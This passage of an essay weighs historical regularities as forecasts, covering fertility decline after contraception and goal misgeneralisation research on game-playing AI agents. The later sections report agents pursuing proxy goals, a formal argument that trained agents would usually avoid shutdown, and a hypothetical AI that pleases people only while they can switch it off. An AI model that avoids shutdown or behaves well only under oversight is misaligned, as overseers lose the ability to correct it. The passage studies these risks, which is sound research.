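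For such cases Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", which means working out what the causes would do and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the support strongly favours one side. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Human engineers produced this regularity. If minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, he would confidently predict faster progress but not a new doubling time.

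Hanson rejected the contrast between deep causes and surface similarities. Every comparison ignores some details, he argued, and which details matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's colour doesn't affect how hard it is to carry, but it matters to someone who wants to hang the hammer on a wall. Economists had spent decades testing their concepts of innovation and growth on many cases, and he thought farming, industry and machine intelligence were relevantly similar in those terms. He distrusted concepts invented for one remote event, because they are easy to invent and hard to evaluate. He advised testing an idea on nearby cases before applying it to distant ones.

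Yudkowsky answered that putting farming and self-improving AI in one category already assumes a theory of what causes what. He also asked how Hanson would have forecast human intelligence using only concepts testable before it appeared. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to forecast it well.

That concession means that a forecaster who follows Hanson's rule strictly will miss some events of a new kind. But the rule also protects against many bad theories, and Hanson himself put the chance that his series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. In a later exchange, *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said that the real issue is how well grounded the concepts are.

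This exchange, like Yudkowsky's dialogue about language, was about capability, not family life. A forecast about family life needs a claim about motives, for example that people use new means to pursue old ends. Hanson's advice is useful here because anyone can test that claim on hundreds of inventions before applying it to an unprecedented one.

### What changed and what did not

Garfinkel lists differences between farming societies and modern ones. In the farming era most production was agricultural, energy came mainly from plants and muscles, and goods and news moved no faster than wind or animals could carry them. Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree. The earlier change from foraging to farming was equally deep, because people who move camp regularly can't accumulate much property.

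Suppose an observer before farming had written down some general statements about human life. Their fates would have differed:

| Statement | After farming | After industry |
|---|---|---|
| People live in small bands that move around | Mostly false | False |
| Most people's main work is getting food | True | False |
| Parents can expect to lose some of their children | True | Mostly false |
| Most adults form lasting pairs | True | Mostly true |
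| People compete for status | True | True |
| People eat | True | True |

The statements that failed mostly describe how people got what they wanted, or conditions they would gladly have changed. Those that held come closer to describing the wants themselves. Farmers ate bread instead of game, and a rich man displayed cattle where his great-grandson might display a car. This fits the view that motives persist while behaviour changes with the available means.

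Farming and industry severely tested only some of the broad pattern. People had no choice about eating, so its persistence is uninformative. Pair bonding was better tested, because wages, shops and rented rooms allow many people to live comfortably alone, which would have been dangerous for a forager. Most adults still form couples at some point, which is evidence that people want partners for more than economic reasons.

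Anyone who cites the record should therefore say exactly what counts as normal behaviour before checking whether it continued. "People will go on working for a living" and "people will go on seeking status" are both claims that normality will continue, but the first could prove false even if the second proved true. Hanson, for example, thinks the next mode will probably come from emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, and he predicts the largest break in output in history. Yet in the IEEE Spectrum article he expects emulations to do the same sorts of things that humans have long done.

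### AI as a normal technology

This dispute is now about whether AI belongs with earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it does in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They rejected the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

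Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a time of much stronger AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They regard this as the start of the analysis, because reformers might find ways to speed up the trials.

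They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. They say most tests of this ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI does much worse on open-ended work. In their own first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models.

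Kapoor and colleagues rely less on the historical record than the name of their argument suggests. Factory owners took decades to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, and Kapoor and colleagues expect a similar delay with AI because they think people and organisations will still be slow to change. The earlier delay alone would not justify that forecast.

Critics answer that AI could remove this cause. Earlier machines helped people think or spared them physical effort, but AI can increasingly do the thinking itself, including that needed to run an organisation. They add that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions that adopt a technology, and little evidence of what the technology can eventually do. Chess is a small precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but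 as programs improved, the human partner stopped adding anything.

Hanson (2008) explains how such a change could come suddenly after a long normal period. He pictures tasks as a landscape, with the ones people do best on high ground and the ones machines do best under water. The water rises as machines improve. So far it has covered a little land at a time, and the remaining human work has usually become more valuable. But if many human jobs lie on a wide plateau at nearly the same height, one more small rise could flood them all. The long record of machines helping workers would then be a poor guide to what happened next, even though it was accurate.

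### Whether the exemption can be tested

Sceptics object that the claim "AI is different" can protect a forecast from any evidence. A believer can dismiss comparisons with earlier technologies by replying that superintelligence belongs to no earlier class, and can dismiss any obstacle by replying that enough intelligence would find a way round it. Present AI systems can't count against the forecast either, because they aren't yet superintelligent. Sceptics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so nobody should trust armchair deductions about a machine that doesn't exist.

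The comparison with historians is a fair warning, but it applies to both sides. If nobody fully understands why industry began, nobody can be confident that something similar won't happen again. The complaint about evidence is more serious, because some people do argue in the way it describes.

A forecaster may reasonably treat a case as an exception to history if they name the cause of the old regularity and say what we should soon see if the new case removes that cause. Hanson's account of industry suggests what to look for. In 1750 world product was doubling about once a century, but the number of scientific journals was doubling about every 15 years, close to the pace the whole economy later reached. Hanson considers this only weak evidence that science was the driving force, but it illustrates how a new mode of growth could be visible while it was still small.

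Fast-growing activities are common, but nearly all slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them. The test is therefore whether the fast-growing part keeps its pace as its share of the economy rises. A commenter under Garfinkel's review imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up 10 percent of the total, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth. By Roodman's figures, the world economy grew by less than four percent a year between 2000 and 2019. If the automated part instead slowed to the pace of everything else while it was still small, that would be evidence against the view that AI will escape the old limits.

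The trials that Kapoor and colleagues are running could also count against their own view. If AI agents begin to produce open-ended research that experts accept, one reason for expecting slow change will be gone. That reason will be stronger if the agents keep failing at such research while their scores on verifiable tasks rise.

Forecasts about behaviour can be tested in the same way. New options rarely reach everyone at once, so if someone predicts that a certain option will lead people to abandon an ancestral pattern, they can check whether those who already have the option have done so.

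## Contraception and artificial sweeteners

Hundreds of millions of people can already taste sweetness while taking in almost no energy, and have sex with very little chance of pregnancy. No forager had either option, so we can compare how people behaved before these options arrived with how they have behaved since.

### Sweetness without energy

Ripe fruit and honey are sweet and full of energy, so for most of history a sweet taste was a good sign of calories. Saccharin, discovered in 1879, is sweet but has no calories. Aspartame, discovered in 1965, has about as many calories per gram as sugar but is roughly 200 times as sweet. About a fifth of a gram can therefore replace the 39 grams of sugar in a can of cola, which reduces the calories from about 156 to less than one.

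In a LessWrong discussion about AI, one commenter cited aspartame as a reason not to trust past regularities. Someone who reasoned that sweet foods would always be high in calories, because they always had been, would have been wrong. The commenter admitted that people still mostly use real sugar, but thought this was only because their abilities are limited, and that with unlimited abilities they would keep only the taste.

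Artificial sweeteners broke the link between sweetness and calories, but people went on liking sweet things as before. The sweeteners also made it easier to tell what people had liked about sweet food. When honey was the sweetest thing available, a person who wanted sweetness and a person who wanted calories would both have eaten it, so watching them eat honey gave a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two motives. In a modern shop, where ordinary and diet cola stand side by side at similar prices, a customer who takes the diet version isn't buying it for the energy.

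People who drink diet cola don't starve, however, because they also get hungry, and sweeteners don't relieve hunger. Natural selection had left people with several motives that led them to eat enough, and sweeteners satisfy only one of these, the desire for sweetness. Similarly, the effect of contraception depends on how far people had children only because they wanted sex.

### Births since 1960

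Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if she had them at the current rate for each age. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable in the long run. It is slightly above two because slightly more than half of newborns are boys and some girls die before they can have children.

| Place | Around 1960 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
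| World | 5.3 | 2.25 (2024) |
| United States | 3.7 | 1.63 (2024) |
| India | 5.9 | 1.9 (2025) |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 0.87 (2025) |

The newest world figure comes from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition, and the 1963 figure comes from Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*. The recent figure for the United States comes from the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), the one for India from Eastern Mirror's *India’s population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025), and the one for Singapore from IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

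More than two thirds of humanity now live in countries with fertility below the replacement rate, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projected that global fertility would fall below that rate around 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think it probably already has, for the first time in history.

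Annual fertility rates can exaggerate a fall because they drop when women postpone having children. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the children women had over their lifetimes. Those numbers have fallen too, partly because more women have no children and because mothers have fewer.

Fertility can fall below replacement without most people doing anything unusual. Imagine 100 women of whom 10 have no children, 15 have one, 40 have two, 25 have three and 10 have four. Together they have 210 children, which is the replacement rate. If 10 of the women with two children had none instead, and 20 of those with three had two, the total would drop to 170. Each generation would then be about a fifth smaller than the last, even though 70 of the 100 women had as many children as before.

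Singapore has gone much further, with a fertility rate of 0.87. Without migration, each generation at that rate would be about 41 percent of the size of the one before it, and after three generations only 7 percent would be left. No ancestral population can have had so few surviving children for long, because it would have disappeared. Whatever people's motives are, this outcome is well outside the ancestral pattern.

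### What contraceptives contributed

Birth rates began to fall long before the contraceptive pill, which the United States approved in 1960. French couples were having smaller families by the late eighteenth century. White American women averaged about seven children in 1800 and just over two in the late 1930s. Couples limited their families by marrying later, abstaining, withdrawing, using early condoms or ending pregnancies.

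Cannell notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old and that many tribal peoples knew of contraceptive herbs. Parents could also limit their families through infanticide. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala quotes a study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended this way. People have therefore long been able to have sex and raise few children, and modern contraceptives mainly made this easier, safer and more reliable.

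Part of the fall in births did not reduce the number of children who reached adulthood. Parents need four births to expect two surviving adults when half of all children die young, but only two when nearly all survive. Better child survival could therefore explain a fall from four births to two with no change in the family size people wanted, but it can't explain a fall from two to one.

O’Sullivan (2023) argues that historical evidence gives little support to the idea that higher incomes, city life or education drive the decline, although income and schooling are the usual explanations for the rest of it. Recent comparisons also make income alone a poor explanation. Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with Fernández-Villaverde, that Europe now has a higher fertility rate than Thailand, and Tokyo a higher one than Mexico City.

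Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. They say none of the common explanations fits this, and conjecture that "modernity itself" makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none. This describes the change more than it explains it, though it does locate the change in the kind of choices that the 30 imaginary women made.

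The clearest way to isolate the effect of contraceptives is to offer them in some places and not in others nearby. In 1977, health workers in Matlab, a poor rural area of Bangladesh, began visiting women at home to offer contraceptives in about half of the villages. Births there fell to roughly 15 percent below those in the other villages, which had only the ordinary government services. But births also fell steeply in the other villages. Easier access reduced births, but most of the decline must have had other causes, including a wish for fewer children.

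Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, IntelliNews reports, yet its fertility rate has fallen from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. The rate might have fallen further without the money. Still, people who can afford children and are able to have them often choose not to, and a forecaster needs to explain that choice.

### Who goes to the sperm bank

Soares argues that humans are not trying to maximise their genetic fitness at all. In an essay published as So8res, he imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that finds safe places and food more accurately than your feelings do, without making you less appealing to mates. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would accept, but Soares would refuse. He grants that many people care deeply about having children, and claims only that they regularly give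 up some fitness for other things.

A forager would presumably have refused the offer too, so the thought experiment shows what people want but is no evidence that they have changed.

TekhneMakre commented under the essay that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay the banks. Gwern's *Ethical sperm donation* quotes an article saying that the average donor at Cryos, a big Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children. A woman shares half as many genes with her brother's child as with her own, so talking her brother into becoming an average Cryos donor would do as much for her fitness as having 12 children herself. Thomas Kwa observed that even women who care a great deal about their children neither try this nor donate eggs.

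Martin Randall pointed out that sperm banks accept few applicants and that customers pass over many of the donors they accept. Donors must also donate regularly and abstain in between, which makes it harder to find a partner.

Demand also limits how many men can donate sperm. In a country with 2,000 births a year from donated sperm, 80 new donors a year could father all the children, at 25 each. Even if every man wanted to donate, almost none could, so the number who try is better evidence of what men want than the number who succeed. TekhneMakre asked what fraction of men have even had their sperm tested. Nearly any man in a rich country could do so, and if men were maximising fitness, testing would be as routine as a driving test.

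A real fitness maximiser would go to greater lengths. One comment under Tekofsky's *some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares that Tekofsky later marked as deprecated, describes a man who meets or fakes every requirement and donates sperm as often as possible under a dozen false names. A few men do behave somewhat like this, but their rarity is strong evidence that people in general don't maximise fitness.

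A man who ignores sperm banks is still following the ancestral pattern, so his behaviour is not evidence that people are leaving it. It counts against Soares's opponents about fitness, but slightly in favour of anyone who expects people to go on living much as they did.

### Sotala's defence of human motives

Sotala thinks it was a mistake to expect people to pursue fitness. Suppose someone breeds moths for pale wings. In Sotala's example, each copy of the pale gene leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. The pale gene has the higher fitness, but the breeder is choosing moths for their colour, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favours each gene. If the breeder preferred dark moths, the dark gene would have the higher fitness.

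One critic replied that when a breeder picks a colour, fitness follows from colour, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths survive and breed, and the favoured colour follows from that. The critic therefore thought it reasonable to say that natural selection favours survival and reproduction. That seems right, but Sotala can accept it and still argue that selection shaped people's minds by favouring particular desires, such as wanting to have sex, have children and look after them.

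People mostly still have those desires. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 78 percent of people had or wanted children. People have always weighed children against other things. Forager families are smaller than farming ones partly because foragers must carry their infants and feed them for many years, whereas farmers can put children to work. Sotala suggests that people still use the same mental process to weigh these things, and mentions Hanson's idea that wealth is returning people to forager habits.

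The comparison with foragers works better for attitudes than for the number of children. Forager populations that lasted for thousands of generations raised at least two children per woman to adulthood on average, and today's Singaporeans don't. If 22 percent of women have no children, the others need about 2.7 each to keep the population steady, and in most countries they have fewer.

The theory may also be as flexible as a loose description of the ancestral pattern, because a process that weighs many desires differently in each culture could explain a country averaging either six children per woman or one.

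A similar worry arises about status. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the drive for status has carried over well into modern life. In a footnote, the author wonders whether this is an illusion, because what we now call status may be only the parts of the ancestral drive that survived. The author later called the essay badly written, but the question is fair. A motive is much better evidence of continuity if someone described it before checking whether it lasted.

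In reply to the critic, Sotala agrees that contraception shows that a desire keeps operating after its results have changed, so training an AI to do something in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will do the same in another. Sotala rejects another conclusion that people draw from contraception, that we should expect the AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable, because most people still want and raise children.

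The critic thought the first conclusion was enough to cause alarm. An AI might make people happy only because they can switch it off, and it might stop once they can't, without any change in its motives. Sotala has fairly good evidence that human motives have lasted, but this example shows why that evidence would not reassure someone who cares mainly about results.

### Whether selection will bring children back

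Low fertility might correct itself. Tekofsky argued in the comments on Soares's essay that contraception has created a new selection pressure. When sex led to children, a person could leave many descendants without particularly wanting any. Now people who want children leave more descendants than people who only want sex, so over a few generations the wish for children should spread.

For this to happen, differences in fertility must be partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation between people. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports estimates for modern populations that mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4. One of the studies it draws on followed Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910. Among the women, heritability was close to zero before birth rates began to fall and reached 0.4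 to 0.5 while they were falling. The youngest of these women turned 50 in 1960, so the pill cannot explain the increase.

A natural explanation is that inherited differences in how much women wanted children had little effect until women could act on them. If so, new options revealed differences in motive that could not be seen in the earlier record. An observer who counted children in 1800 could not have told which families would have fewer children once they had a choice. But the wish for children is only one possible cause, and Collins and Page take no position on which inherited traits matter.

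To forecast the effect of selection, they use an equation from animal breeding:

change in fertility every five years = (h² / g) × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, set at 0.3, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation, set at 6. The current fertility rate is f, and θ is the average number of children in a child's family. θ is higher than f because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average per woman is 2, but the average family size for their four children is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.

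Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, so θ always equals f + 1. Apart from random variation, fertility therefore rises by 0.3/6 = 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever its current level.

They apply this only to countries where birth rates have finished falling from high to low. They project a world fertility rate of 2.21 by 2100, against 1.82 when they leave heritability out, and a world population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. For Europe, they project a fertility rate of 2.46 instead of 1.83.

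The rise is slow compared with recent falls. If Singapore's fertility rate rose from 0.87 by 0.3 per generation, it would take about four generations to return to 2.1. Without migration, births would by then be about 14 percent of today's number. In the United States, the selection effect in the model would have added about 0.17 children per woman between 2007 and 2024. The rate instead fell by 0.49, so if selection had that effect, everything else combined lowered the rate by about 0.66.

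Collins and Page accept that new ways of living could keep fertility low, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. As in the argument from new options, selection favours people who keep having children despite the options of their own time, but their descendants may face different ones. The heritability of fertility can also change quickly, as it did in Denmark, and the genes involved may differ between countries.

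Children of large families don't always have large families themselves. Suppose the women in a religious community average three children, about 1.5 of them daughters, but 40 percent of the daughters leave and adopt the small families of the surrounding society. Only 0.9 daughters per woman remain, so the community shrinks despite its high birth rate. Even groups with many children have been having fewer. Surveys of 48 mostly developing countries found that in all but two, women born more recently had had fewer children by the age of 30.

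In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, posted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared the forecasts and noted that the recovery in the Collins and Page model begins only around 2060. The recovery also depends on fertility first levelling off near replacement. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, one of the two conceded that it is a fair question whether heritability will lift fertility back above replacement. Geruso and Spears find that where lifetime births have fallen low, they have not recovered. But no country has had low fertility for more than a few generations, so selection has had little time to work.

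If selection eventually raises birth rates, it will do so by changing what people want. More people will want children for their own sake, and fewer will have them as a result of wanting other things. Birth rates would then return to their old level, but people would have children for a different mixture of motives. At present, birth rates have changed while people's motives have mostly stayed the same.

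Someone in 1960 could have predicted that people would stay normal, meaning that they would go on wanting sex, partners, status and, in most cases, children. That prediction would have been right so far. But the same words could also have meant that each generation would go on having enough children to replace itself, which has turned out to be wrong in most countries.

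## Game-playing agents moved to new levels

The health workers in Matlab could choose which villages to offer contraceptives, but not what the villagers already wanted. Researchers who train AI agents to play simple video games control both. They decide what an agent encounters while it is learning, then change one thing and watch what it does. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if reward tends to follow it.

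### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known of these experiments used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

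Once the agents played these levels well, the researchers gave them new levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent can do more damage than an incompetent one.

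Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. The agent collected the coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. Most of the coins the agent collected were therefore probably just in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think it did slightly better than the program because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the agent left the coin in plain view behind it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

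Moving the coin therefore doesn't always create a real test. Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that seeks the coin, and it succeeded 71.70 percent of the time. One collected coin favours coin-seeking over simply heading right by a likelihood ratio of 0.717/0.555, or about 1.3. An observer who only counted coins would typically need about 80 levels to reach odds of 100 to 1, whereas the level in which the agent jumped against the wall would be nearly enough by itself to show which goal the agent had.

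The original training levels could not show which goal an agent was pursuing. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end were always in the same place, so an agent pursuing any one of them would have earned the same reward. Every level therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and 100,000 levels gave no more evidence than one. The agents became skilled by training on many different layouts, but they learned nothing about which goal to pursue because the coin's position never varied.

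To find out what the agents were pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that agents could pass through. The agents did so all 114 times they reached it, which suggests they had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But each agent also had a separate part that estimated future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, and nobody could have discovered this from the training levels.

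In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the trainers meant "line" or "yellow", and the training did not distinguish between the two.

The researchers changed the game in these experiments, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose own growing skill changed its situation. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience was equally consistent with "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Then it became good enough to clear the whole forest, and usually did. It earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop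 sustainably. In a version where the last trees could not grow back, it never got the chance to learn this.

Among the games, this is the closest match to the argument from new options. The agent did not overcut early in its record because it lacked the ability.

### How many informative levels it takes

Langosco and colleagues found that the agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, and that more variety helped further. Later work shows that such a small share is not always enough.

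In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied "distinguishing levels", in which an agent could pursue a proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the true goal. A proxy goal usually calls for the same behaviour as the true goal. For example, if a mouse should find cheese but might have learned to go to the top left corner, most levels with the cheese somewhere else are distinguishing.

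The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. The agents were then tested on distinguishing levels alone. Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. The last column of the table gives results for the best of several methods that select levels the agent handles badly.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training | Share needed by the best alternative |
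|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% | 0.001%, the lowest tested |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% | 0.001%, the lowest tested |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% | 0.001%, the lowest tested |

One of their theorems explains why ordinary training can fail. Suppose the best possible average score is 1, and training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of it. If 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01, so training can stop while the mouse still has the wrong goal. If 10 percent are distinguishing and the mouse scores nothing on them, it loses 0.10 and training has to continue. The theorem shows that the wrong goal can persist when the share of distinguishing levels is small, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

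These are the shares of distinguishing levels needed to teach an agent, and an observer needs much less. When 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, the mouse that always goes to the corner can average 99 percent. Someone who saw only that average would think its record was clean, but someone who watched the mouse on 20 distinguishing levels would see it miss the cheese in most of them. The earlier calculation, in which fifty declined opportunities gave near certainty, assumed that the observer had picked out the opportunities. Averaging them with thousands of uninformative cases can hide the evidence they provide.

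The alternative methods rely on regret, the gap between the best score possible on a level and the score the agent gets. A mouse that walks past the cheese to an empty corner has high regret, so the training program saves that level and makes the agent practise it again. One version also slightly alters saved levels to produce similar ones. A rare informative level can then take up a large part of the training.

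Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly in this way would do well on any mixture of the available levels, but real programs fall short of that. The results in the last column come from a program that could calculate the best possible score exactly, which is rarely feasible outside simple games. When the same program had to estimate the best possible score from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training at keys and chests, where agents seldom get a high score by chance.

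A seemingly generous share of informative experience can still be too small for ordinary training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also collect shields for protection, but it earned reward only for apples, never for shields. Its training games lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, learned to switch to apples.

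### Drawing a goal at random

Several goals can fit the same training, so a forecaster needs a way to judge which one an agent has learned. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In CoinRun, the set includes reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one goal from this set at random.

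They then imagine the agent in a new situation where it can shut itself down or carry on. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state the agent can be in. Suppose that carrying on leads to three rooms, that the agent can stay in any of them for ever, and that it values reward one step later at 90 percent of reward now. Staying in a room is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the room's reward, whereas the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once.

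If shutdown has a reward of 100 and the rooms have rewards of 5, 6 and 7, the agent shuts down, because a room is worth ten times its reward and the best one is worth only 70. If the 100 is swapped with the reward of any room, that room becomes worth 1,000 and the agent carries on. The agent never visited these states in training, so each swapped goal fits the training exactly as well as the original. Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four states, 6 lead to shutdown and 18 do not.

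Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour carrying on. With n rooms instead of three, the proof shows that at least n/(n + 1) of goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 99 percent with 99 rooms. This is because carrying on leads to many outcomes and shutdown is only one, so the agent need not dislike shutdown as such.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent has learned a goal and that the number of states and actions is finite, which is a mild condition for a computer game. They also assume that rewards can't be negative. This excludes many ordinary games that subtract points for every step, where ending early can be the best way to limit losses. The agent must give future rewards enough weight for repeated rewards to matter. It must also be unable to get back from the new situation to any state it met in training, because the rewards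 of those familiar states can't be swapped.

The result depends mostly on the assumption of a random draw. This assumption implies that training gives no information about unseen states, so the result would be the same after ten training levels or ten million. In terms of Goodman's riddle, it gives every version of "grue" the same weight as "green".

CoinRun is evidence against this assumption. If a level with a moved coin has 500 places an agent could go, an agent with randomly drawn rewards for those places would head for the far right about once in 500 levels. The real agents generally went there, and Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the training from different random starting points. Training evidently produces some compatible goals more often than others. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be more likely if they are simpler than the true goal or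 bring reward more often. A discussion on GreaterWrong, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, similarly raises the question of whether training has a built-in Occam's razor.

The most detailed test so far is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses or blue diamonds in mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the rest learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had seen in training.

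The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. For about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This supports the assumption that the agents had learned something like a goal. It doesn't count against the goals having been drawn at random, because an agent with random but fixed tastes would also choose consistently.

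Brown and Young could predict the agents' preferences from their training, which is evidence that the preferences were not random. Agents tended to seek objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. A simple model with 57 adjustable numbers, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The study used one type of neural network and one kind of game, and trained each agent only once. The agents that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had put colour before shape, so which feature matters more probably depends on the details.

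Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses might still favour diamonds over other objects when it met them again. Its second-stage record would contain only red crosses, so an observer who saw only that record would have no sign of the older preference.

If training doesn't draw goals at random, the share of possible goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown, n/(n + 1), need not equal the probability that a trained agent will avoid it. The probability could be higher, or it could be lower, for example if training to accept shutdown in familiar settings carries over to new ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a more modest argument, which shows that there is a risk without estimating its size and doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. If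 two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that could produce any capable agent whose behaviour fits the training might produce one with the wrong goal.

A record can still narrow the range of what an agent might do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that has learned how well two treatments work on average. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. The AI's goal is known, but two different beliefs about how the body works would fit all its past experience and lead it to choose different treatments. It could prefer one treatment by up to 0.4 or the other by up to 0.8. With no evidence at all, it could prefer either by up to 1.

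The doctors can therefore learn something from the record, but not enough to rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues show that the record is more informative if the new condition was common in training, or if the AI learned in several different environments. If the doctors know only that something has changed, but not how, they can't rule out anything.

### Evidence outside the games

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the evidence for goal misgeneralisation "currently weak". All the examples in the review were demonstrations, and some relied on very crude differences between training and test, such as moving cheese that had always been in one corner during training. None had caused harm in the real world. Hadshar also noted that a system with the wrong goal will often fail visibly at its job, so nobody is likely to deploy it. For example,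 a program that judges a tumour malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph does badly on more varied photographs.

The point about crude differences is right, but it matters more for some conclusions than for others. CoinRun, like the example of the first language users, shows that a long record of normal behaviour can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens in systems whose makers are trying to avoid it.

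Hadshar also objected that researchers could see only the agents' behaviour, so they could not know what goal, if any, the agents had learned. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later looked inside a CoinRun agent. They let it ask an expert for help when it was unsure what to do. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better.

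Trinh and colleagues then trained a second program to control when the agent requests help. When this program received the picture on the screen, it triggered requests 11.4 percent of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the agent's internal summary of the picture, it triggered requests less often with the coin present (6.1 percent) than without it (13.4 percent). They conclude that the agent probably had no internal representation of the coin.

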